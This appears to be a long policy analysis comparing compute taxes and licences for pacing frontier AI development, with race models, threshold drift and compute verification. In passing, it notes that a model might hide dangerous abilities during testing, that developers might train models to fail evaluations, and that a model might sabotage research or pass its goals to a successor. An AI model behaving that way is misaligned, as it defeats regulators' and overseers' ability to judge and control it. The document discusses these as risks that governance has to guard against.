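In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. But if people can learn only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 article in which the economist Joshua Gans finds that learning through use can justify faster adoption, as long as adoption is reversible.

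Both kinds of learning matter for frontier AI. Researchers can study existing models during a pause, which may show whether a larger model would be safe, but some dangerous abilities may appear only after the larger model is trained. A developer can delete a model only while it holds every copy, so publication is irreversible. A licence could therefore allow a training run on condition that the developer keeps the model secure and doesn't publish it without further permission. The regulator would learn from the run while keeping the decision mostly reversible. A flat tax on FLOP gives the developer no reason to keep the model secure or unpublished, since the bill is the same either way.

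*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing lines of research and finds that liability after the harm outperforms restrictions in advance in many situations, though the best policy depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the version published in 2025 also finds that an unrestricted tax in advance achieves the first best. They attribute their different result to developers' private beliefs. Under liability, the regulator doesn't have to predict the harm, which is an advantage when the harm is limited and developers judge the risk sensibly, but a liability ruling after an irreversible catastrophe would come too late.

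A regulator may also not know how quickly a developer learns about the dangers of its own models. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) examines this problem. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, it finds that the most robust policy is an adaptive sandbox, in which the regulator changes the limit on quantity over time.

Applied to training, this would limit how fast the compute used per run could grow, depending on the evidence. For example, a regulator could start with a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and double it every six months if tests of the latest models found nothing alarming. The ceiling would then pass 10²⁷ FLOP after two years. If a test went badly, the regulator could hold the ceiling until researchers had found the cause. A rising ceiling needs less foresight than a single decision about how much training to allow, since officials can reconsider at each step.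 But the tests have to reveal the danger before it causes a catastrophe. If a model hid its most dangerous abilities during testing, the regulator would keep raising the ceiling.

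## What each instrument does to a race between developers

The developer in the last section's main model could take its time over testing because nobody could overtake it. Frontier labs do have rivals, and much of the profit from a new AI model may go to whoever builds it first. A lab in that position buys compute partly to beat its rivals, which changes how it responds to a tax.

### Taxing a contest

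In a standard economic model of a race, n labs compete for a prize V, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute they buy. Compute costs c per unit, and a tax adds t. If a lab buys x units and its rivals buy R units between them, its expected profit is

Vx/(x + R) − (c + t)x.

The lab keeps buying until the next unit adds no more to its expected winnings than it costs:

VR/(x + R)² = c + t.

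If the labs are identical, R = (n − 1)x, and each buys

x = (n − 1)V / (n²(c + t)).

With three labs, a prize of $100 billion and compute at $1 billion per unit, each lab buys about 22.2 units. A tax of $9 billion per unit raises the cost to $10 billion, and each lab buys only about 2.2 units. Each lab still spends $22.2 billion, of which $20 billion is now tax. Its chance of winning is still one in three, so its expected profit is still $11.1 billion.

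A tax can therefore slow a race, even if every lab is determined to win. But cutting compute by 90 percent takes a tax of 900 percent, because when all the labs cut back, each remaining unit adds more to a lab's chance of winning, so labs will pay more for it. A tax on only one lab reduces that lab's compute much more. If all three labs' costs doubled, each would still buy 11.1 units, whereas a lab whose costs alone doubled would drop out, and the other two would buy 25 units each.

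The amount of compute is also proportional to the prize. Suppose the government sets the tax at $9 billion because it thinks the prize is $100 billion, but the prize is really $300 billion. Each lab then buys 6.7 units instead of 2.2, three times as much as the government expected. A licence that limited each lab to 2.2 units would hold in both cases, if the government could enforce it. Enforcement would be harder with the larger prize, because one more unit would be worth $30 billion to a lab instead of $10 billion. The prize is probably largest when the winning model is most capable, so profit and danger rise together here too, which favours a cap.

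### A common limit on speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a danger that all the labs share. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race covers the same period as in Gan's paper on risk ceilings and ends when AI surpasses top human experts. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a prize worth half of the industry's final value, and a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning.

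A lab that finishes a month earlier gains 0.25 percent of its expected value by being paid sooner and another 2.5 percent from better odds of winning. But its own speed adds only a third as much danger as the same change at all three labs would. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by at least

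3 × (0.0025 + 0.025) = 0.0825.

If the labs acted together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0025, because one of them gets the prize in any case. Gan's common rule is the research share that maximises their joint payoff:

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
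| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Making the prize independent of speed removes 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate the chance of catastrophe under racing from that under the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. This share depends on which change is made first. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and making the prize independent of speed then removes only 39 percent of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

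The main inputs are assumptions. Gan again took the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, assumed the size of the prize, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend exactly half their compute on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make labs race at that speed, and what would happen if a common rule replaced the contest. It doesn't predict how fast labs will race. If the full-speed risk were below about 12 percent, the contest wouldn't be needed to explain the speed. The 69-month figure is also very sensitive to the assumptions. A research share of 0.06 percent is almost a halt, and the labs finish only because their total compute doubles every six months.

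A government could impose the common rule by making the research share a condition of a licence, or it could try to reach the same speed with a tax, though Gan considers neither instrument. When all three labs follow the rule, a lab that finishes a month before the others gains 2.75 percent of its expected value and loses about 0.08 percent to the added danger. A charge of about 2.7 percent of expected value for each month a lab finishes before month 69 would cancel the net gain. For a lab with an expected value of $1 trillion, the charge would be $27 billion a month.

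If a head start helped twice as much as the tax authority thought, the gain would be 5.25 percent a month before accounting for the added danger, and every lab would want to speed up despite the tax. A limit on research shares would still hold. But an ordinary training licence might not impose this limit, because a lab can do a lot of capability research in experiments too small to need a licence. Gan's result supports a binding rule that covers every lab much more strongly than it supports either a tax or a licence as the way to impose one.

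### Effects on safety spending

A tax on compute can also change how much labs spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a contest in which each developer divides the compute it buys between performance and safety. The developer's performance, p, and the odds that it avoids a disaster, s, are

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the compute a developer uses for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how fast safety and performance improve with compute. The most important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

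Suppose α and β are both ½, and a higher price for compute leads a developer to halve both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance. If θ is 2, they rise to about 12.7 to 1, or 93 percent. If θ is ½, they fall to about 7.6 to 1, or 88 percent. Developers in the full model may also change how they divide their compute, but the direction of the effect is the same. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

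Jensen and colleagues tested this result by computer at many values but did not prove it, and nobody knows the right value of θ for frontier AI. For some products, θ could even be negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but wasn't safe, so improving one quality may help with the other. A tax that exempted safety research would avoid most of the problem because it wouldn't make safety work more expensive, but the tax authority would have to distinguish safety research from other work.

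A licence that set safety conditions without limiting speed could lose some of its benefit, because labs might respond by racing harder. In Gan's model, they do this when the danger falls. If safety research were 25 percent more productive and labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

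Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Even if the accord led every lab to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, the labs would put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. The finding that the accord doesn't slow the race follows almost directly from the assumption that it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Gan doesn't model the audits themselves, so the result leaves out any delay that a strict auditor might cause.

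### Limiting the number of labs

A government could also slow a race by issuing only a few licences. In the simple contest, reducing the number of labs from three to two cuts their total compute from 66.7 units to 50, but each remaining lab buys more compute than before. So limiting the number of licences without limiting the size of training runs would protect the licence holders more than it slowed them.

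Gan's model is more favourable to this policy. With two labs instead of three, each bears more of the danger from its own research and has fewer rivals to take the prize from. Research falls from 50 to 11 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent, still far above the 6 percent under a common rule. With four or five labs, the chance is 81 percent.

A tax may also reduce the number of labs if a training run has to reach a minimum size. Suppose a lab in the simple contest cannot win unless it buys at least 20 units. A tax above 67 percent drives out one of the three labs, and a tax above 150 percent drives out a second. The last one stays in until the tax reaches 400 percent. Each lab that remains still buys 20 units. The tax removes the labs least able to pay, which are not necessarily the least careful, whereas a licensing agency could choose which labs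 to exclude on safety grounds.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason to treat the number of firms separately from their resources. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when there are many. A compute tax leaves each firm with fewer resources, so in a small industry it could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". Governments could instead limit the number of competitors and support the remaining firms, so that those firms have enough resources for both safety and progress.

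The effect reverses at the number of firms where building AGI no longer has a positive expected value for them. Beyond that point they race even though they expect to lose by it. A simple example shows why. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the lab that builds it safely, but has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two labs $300 billion. A lab with no rival would expect

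0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −$20 billion,

and would not build it. If the other lab is going ahead anyway, staying out has an expected cost of $90 billion. Joining the race gives a half chance of the prize and reduces the expected loss to $55 billion. So each lab races because the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. A ban would get them out of this position, and so would a tax of more than $35 billion on taking part. As UChicago Harris notes, a company in such a race may support common rules out of self-interest.

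Subsidies can also change the number of serious competitors. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a single developer's compute heavily enough can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. An exclusive licence might work similarly, but a developer without rivals might still hurry if finishing sooner was valuable in itself, a motive the model leaves out. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk by pushing the rivals to neglect safety. Even subsidising the more cautious developer can increase the risk if that developer is only slightly more cautious than its rivals.

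### Restraint without a binding rule

In Gan's model, one lab can reduce the risk of catastrophe only a little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about 27 percent of the one that a common rule achieves. A voluntary agreement to follow the common rule would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

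That result depends partly on the assumption that labs choose their speed only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety improves at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A catastrophe can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. Each unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profit by e^α and divides its rival's by e^β.

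In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Between these values, the firms may settle into either pattern. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are

½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and ½ × 2 = 1.

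In one of their examples in the middle range, a leader that temporarily slows while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. If the rival also slowed after catching up, both would do better than in a race. Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh don't model a tax or a licence, and development has no direct cost in their main model. But a profit tax whose rate rises with capability would reduce α. If the hazard is 0.9, reducing α from 2 to just below 1.8 brings the upper cutoff below 0.9, and the racing equilibrium disappears. The tax would have to take about 18 percent of profit for the first unit of capability and compound with each further unit. A licence that held both firms to the speed of safety research would also prevent racing, and nobody would have to work out α. Between the two cutoffs, either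 rule might be needed only until the firms trusted each other to keep pacing. Below the lower cutoff, they would start racing again as soon as the rule ended.

This cooperation is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Suppose again that safety improves at half the firms' top speed. A firm that secretly races for six months before its rival can see the results gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, a long enough delay in detection can make cheating worthwhile if the hazard has an upper limit below the higher cutoff. They suggest placing third-party evaluators inside the companies as a remedy.

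A licence application would reveal a planned training run to the government before it started, and so would a tax that required a declaration and deposit in advance. But to reassure rival labs under either instrument, officials would have to publish the planned compute or at least confirm that each lab was within the agreed limit.

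## Targeting dangerous capability through a measurable proxy

Governments care about what a finished model will be able to do, but a declaration of planned compute shows only how large the training run will be. Compute is the usual proxy for capability because outsiders can measure it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that a government can deny someone chips much more easily than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy.

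Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, would use a compute threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. That suits a licence, because the regulator examines the developer and its plans before deciding. A tax authority would calculate the bill directly from the number of FLOP without such a review, so any error in compute as a proxy for dangerous capability would make the tax too high or too low.

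### The same capability for less compute

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with less compute every year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs

10²⁶ / g²

after two years. That is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if g is 3, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ if g is 6. A fixed threshold just below 10²⁶ would catch the first model and miss its equals two years later. A fixed tax of $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would charge $1 billion for the first model but only $111 million or $28 million for the later ones, which is one ninth or one thirty-sixth as much.

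The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of many tests into one capability score per model. In three families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members share methods and data, the score rose on average by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models also gained about 0.297 a year that extra compute didn't explain. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

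e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on which LLaMA family is used. One gives a factor of 4, another gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50.

Other estimates disagree just as much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows the cheapest model at each level of capability, which is the right comparison for a threshold. It finds a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages, and predicts about 20 for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a factor of only 1.6, but it holds the data fixed, and better data may account for much of the improvement.

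The last column of the table shows how soon a model as capable as the 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model from the first section could be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly factor | Compute after two years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP | Tax after two years, starting from $1 billion | Time for 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to fall to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*) | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | $391 million | 32 months |
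| 3 (older estimate quoted by MIRI) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $111 million | 14 months |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $28 million | 8 months |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 10²⁴ | $10 million | 7 months |
| 20 (MIRI) | 2.5 × 10²³ | $2.5 million | 5 months |

A legislature could lower the threshold or raise the tax rate every year, but it would have to guess by how much. If it cut the threshold by a factor of 3 each year when a factor of 6 was needed, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. Better evidence may come slowly, because companies rarely publish their training compute and capability tests often become too easy within a year or two.

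Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, worries that dangerous training will eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. MIRI's draft treaty leaves sixteen-chip clusters unmonitored, and one of these can do about 10²² FLOP in a week. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²² in about eight years. At a factor of 6, this would take about five years. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to hold AI progress back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as training.

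The decline in required compute may be slower for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the efficiency gain depends on scale. According to Epoch AI, switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which modern language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern continues, small runs will benefit less than large ones, and a cap that kept runs from growing would also slow some of the efficiency gains. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the size of any frontier run.

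### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI mentions, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. At that ratio, a developer could use about 10²⁵ FLOP to copy most of the abilities of a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The law could count the original model's compute toward the copy's total, but the copier might be a foreign rival that bought the answers as an ordinary customer. Lifland and colleagues expect limits on American companies to slow Chinese ones too, partly because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy.

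Reinforcement learning has further weakened the proxy. After a model has learned to predict text from much of the internet in pre-training, reinforcement learning has it attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI used this method for o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

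Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as the frontier advances in a year. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5, and a flat tax on compute would have charged more for GPT-4.5.

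More compute at the time of use can also improve a model's performance. Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could derail governing AI by training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examined how far compute at the time of use can replace training compute. On a set of hard science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. (Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the counts give a factor of 14.) In every period studied, extra tokens stopped helping after a certain point.

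So training compute still limits what a small model can do, and thresholds keep some of their value. But using 14 times as many tokens would be expensive for a company with millions of customers and very cheap for a criminal who needs a single answer.

A training tax makes the substitution more attractive. Suppose a developer can train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and spend $0.5 billion running it, or train one with 10²⁶ FLOP and spend 14 times as much, $7 billion, running it to match the first model's performance. Without a tax, training and running the first model costs $2.6 billion, compared with $7.2 billion for the second. A tax of $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP raises these totals to $12.6 billion and $8.2 billion. The developer switches to the second model and pays $1 billion in tax instead of $10 billion for the same capability.

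### Staying below the line, and saving every unit

A threshold affects behaviour mostly near the line. Suppose a developer would lose $216 million by leaving its chips idle during a 30-day licence review, as in the earlier example, and that each extra 1 percent of compute near 10²⁶ FLOP is worth $20 million to it. The developer would then shrink any run planned at up to 11 percent above the line. (Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and an unusual number of French firms have 49.)

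The developer could also dispute which compute counts towards the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include compute used to generate training data, to repeat work after a run crashes, or to keep training a model after release. A regulator can answer these questions, but every answer gives companies near the threshold a rule to work around. A developer well below the threshold, or one that already has its licence, has no regulatory reason to use less compute.

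A tax on compute gives every developer a reason to save every unit of it. That kind of incentive is the main attraction of a carbon tax, but an AI developer can save compute by inventing a more efficient method, which makes the model no safer. Suppose $2 billion of research would halve the compute needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Without a tax, the research saves $1.05 billion and isn't worth doing. With the tax, it saves $6.05 billion. The tax therefore encourages a discovery that rivals may copy and that speeds up the decline in the table above. A strict cap or a threshold similarly tempts any developer who wants more capability from the compute it's allowed.

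The tax also falls on harmless computing. A university that used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a weather model would owe $10 million on top of about $2 million for the computing. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from this kind of regulation, although they accept that a narrow model trained with little compute can be dangerous.

If a tax exempts runs below 10²⁶ FLOP but charges larger runs for all their compute, crossing the threshold costs $1 billion, and developers have a strong reason to stop just short of it. If the first 10²⁶ FLOP are exempt for everyone, a run 1 percent above the threshold owes only $10 million. The law would have to grant this allowance per company or per model, because an allowance per run would reward developers for splitting their training into several runs.

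Rates could also rise with the size of the run. Suppose the first 10²⁵ FLOP are free, the next 9 × 10²⁵ are taxed at $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and everything above 10²⁶ is taxed at $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP owes $90 million and a run of 10²⁷ owes about $9.1 billion. This schedule suits a danger that grows faster than compute, but efficiency gains erode it much faster than they erode a flat tax, so someone would have to keep lowering the brackets. If efficiency improves by a factor of 6 each year, then after two years a developer can match the capability of the larger run with 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and owes $18 million, about one five-hundredth of the original tax.

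### Measuring capability directly

Tests of the model itself avoid this drift, because two models with the same abilities should get the same score however much compute each one took. No single test stays useful for long, so Ho and colleagues link many of them together with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. The frontier rises by about 0.55 units of C a year, so on a test with an α of 4, a year's progress would raise a frontier model's score from 50 to 90 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 tests, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2026, it changed the index's statistical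 method to give better estimates of uncertainty.

A model's overall score can be a poor measure of the specific ability a regulator is worried about. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. An overall threshold of 165 would have covered Astra but not Fable, even if the regulator's main worry was a model that could write the code for its successor. Separate thresholds for each dangerous ability would fix this, but each would be based on fewer tests.

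The other difficulty is that developers could game the tests. Companies currently want high scores and may train their models for the tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are. A legal threshold would give them a reason to want low scores. A developer could give the model little time to think, supply it with poor tools, or train it to fail at certain tasks. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Lifland and colleagues recommend keeping some tests private and letting outsiders test models that companies use only internally. Both measures would make cheating harder, particularly if the outsiders also chose the test settings.

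A licensing regulator could use compute to decide who must apply, then test checkpoints to decide whether a run may continue. A capability tax is harder to design because the tax authority would have to specify how much expected harm each extra point on the index adds, and it couldn't send a final bill until the model existed. The scores are also noisy. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the cases where the speed hadn't changed. A licensing regulator could tolerate a false alarm that prompted an inspection, but a developer would probably go to court if one automatically doubled its tax bill.

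### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, covering any company whose yearly spending on AI research or on compute passed a set amount. By their count, five to ten American firms build frontier systems. The regulator could examine everything a covered firm does, including its small models, such as o1-mini, its security, and its protection of secret algorithms. A government could license such firms as it licenses banks, or tax only their training. The firm's accounts already contain much of the information needed.

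This trigger misses a small company that follows the leaders. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs $2.1 billion before tax. If the cost of a given capability falls sixfold each year, matching that run costs $58 million two years later. A company could afford that and still spend far too little to be covered. How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want frontier regulation to give the public and government a better understanding of the risks, and watching the leaders is enough for that. A government that wants to keep a capability from spreading needs a rule that also covers the followers.

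### Rules on research compute

In the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States, Lifland and colleagues aim to regulate AI research as a whole instead of individual training runs. Their simplest option is a pause that lasts until companies can resume training under another rule. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

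The next rule, mentioned in the first section, would divide each company's compute, with at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety work. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages. They wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results, and few companies would reveal a valuable capability discovery to their rivals.

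If a rule limits only the share of compute a company can use for capability research, the amount can still grow with the company's total compute. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips uses half of them for capability research, and the rule reduces that share to 5 percent, or 5,000 chips. If its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumed, it will have 50,000 research chips again after about 20 months, and it will have better algorithms to run on them. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

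As an alternative to the shares, a lag would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that it's difficult to say when training ends. A company that updates a model every week could claim that training finished long ago.

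The last option, a cap on risk, would still allow an 11 percent risk over a year if it were set at 1 percent a month. Lifland and colleagues warn that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse the cap.

A tax on research compute alone would target the same activity as the shares. In the simple contest between labs, a 90 percent cut requires compute to cost ten times as much, so a chip that rents for $3 an hour would need a tax of $27 an hour when used for research. If the company in the example cut its research to 5,000 chips, it would pay about $1.2 billion a year. The tax would not change the price of serving customers. A new company with no customers could pay the tax and start work, but could not comply with the 70 percent rule.

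As in the simple contest, a prize three times as large as the government expected would triple the research under the tax, to 15,000 chips, while the share rule would still allow only 5,000. The tax also needs an exemption for safety work, which could use the publication rule. At $27 an hour, relabelling 25,000 chips as safety research would save a company $5.9 billion a year, so auditors would have a lot of work to do. The American think tank IFP has suggested an approach between the two, in which incentives to move resources out of risky automated research begin only after a threshold is crossed. A research tax that took effect at that point would be one such incentive.

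None of these taxes rewards a developer for choosing a safer method that needs more compute. Lifland and colleagues give the example of algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. If the usual method takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a tax of $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would be $1 billion for that method and $10 billion for the safer one. A compute threshold could have the same flaw if only the safer run needed a licence, though the regulator could at least approve that run. Under a cap on risk, the safer method would count in the developer's favour if the assessors could tell it was safer.

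## Detecting and punishing evasion

To enforce either instrument, officials must establish that the computing they can see matches what the developer declares and that there is no computing they can't see. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, including approval before training runs, needs both checks because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

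### Finding the chips

No government seems to keep a full register of AI chips and their owners. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed creating an international one and requiring cloud companies and developers to report the compute they use for training. A register could work much like the one for cars, with the manufacturer recording each sale and later owners reporting when they resell or scrap a chip. New chips would be fairly easy to include because so few factories make them, but chips already in use would be harder to find.

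American export controls are the closest existing equivalent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. The rule classifies subsidiaries by their ultimate parent company, and treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second per chip, the speed in the earlier examples, 760 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule aimed only at frontier runs could therefore ignore most of the customers that this one covers. But officials learn only who has the chips under this rule, not what they are used to compute, and it doesn't yet apply to data centres inside the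 United States.

Without a register, outsiders have to guess how much compute comes from rented chips. In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented foreign chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute, while the introduction to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the share at two-fifths.

Sometimes a finished model contains evidence of the chips that trained it. Before training starts, software fills the model with random numbers and divides this work among a chip's processing units. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 units and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so they leave different statistical patterns in the model. Tom's Hardware reports that a research group called UnemploymentLabs claims to have matched several Chinese models to Blackwell chips this way. The match doesn't show where the chips were or that anyone broke a rule. The method also needs a published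 model, and a developer hiding an illegal run would be unlikely to publish the result.

### Checking what the chips did

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which is often enough to distinguish a huge training run from ordinary business. A developer with its own data centre leaves no such record with anyone else, so an auditor has to start from its accounts. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for

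$5.6 billion ÷ ($3 × 24 × 91) ≈ 855,000 chips

running all quarter. At $2.50 it would pay for more than a million. Accounts can therefore expose a missing data centre, but not a discrepancy of a few percent.

Engineers are working on more exact methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current flowing into a chip matches a reference recording of the declared work. If someone has corrupted the reference, the check can fail without raising an alarm.

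Other tools check the use of finished models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves mathematically that a particular model wrote a particular reply. The proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing the reply, so checking every reply would be impractical, but checking one in 10,000 at random would add only about 0.7 percent to the total chip time. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a system on this principle that catches providers who secretly substitute a cheaper model or bill for too many tokens, and it slows the service by less than 1 percent. Under a token tax, sellers might instead declare too few tokens, but a tax authority could compare their returns with their customers' invoices. It could not do this for a training run, which has no customer to invoice.

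Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that compute thresholds for training still depend on self-reporting because no technical means of verification exists, though their title makes clear that they think one could. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a first general design, intended for critics to attack on paper before anyone tries it in a laboratory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment. It lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and use, among the things that auditors can verify now or soon, given some access and trust. Such trust is hard to place in a developer that has a reason to cheat. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the blogger David (in Somerville), who stresses that he isn't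 an expert, thinks that an international pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### Dean and Larsen's audit scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for all its computing with fairly ordinary tools. For every job on its chips, the company would log who started it, when it started, what type of chip it used and how many hours it ran. For a research job, the log would also include the code, the data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it launched. For a job serving customers, it would include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the conversations will later be used to train a model.

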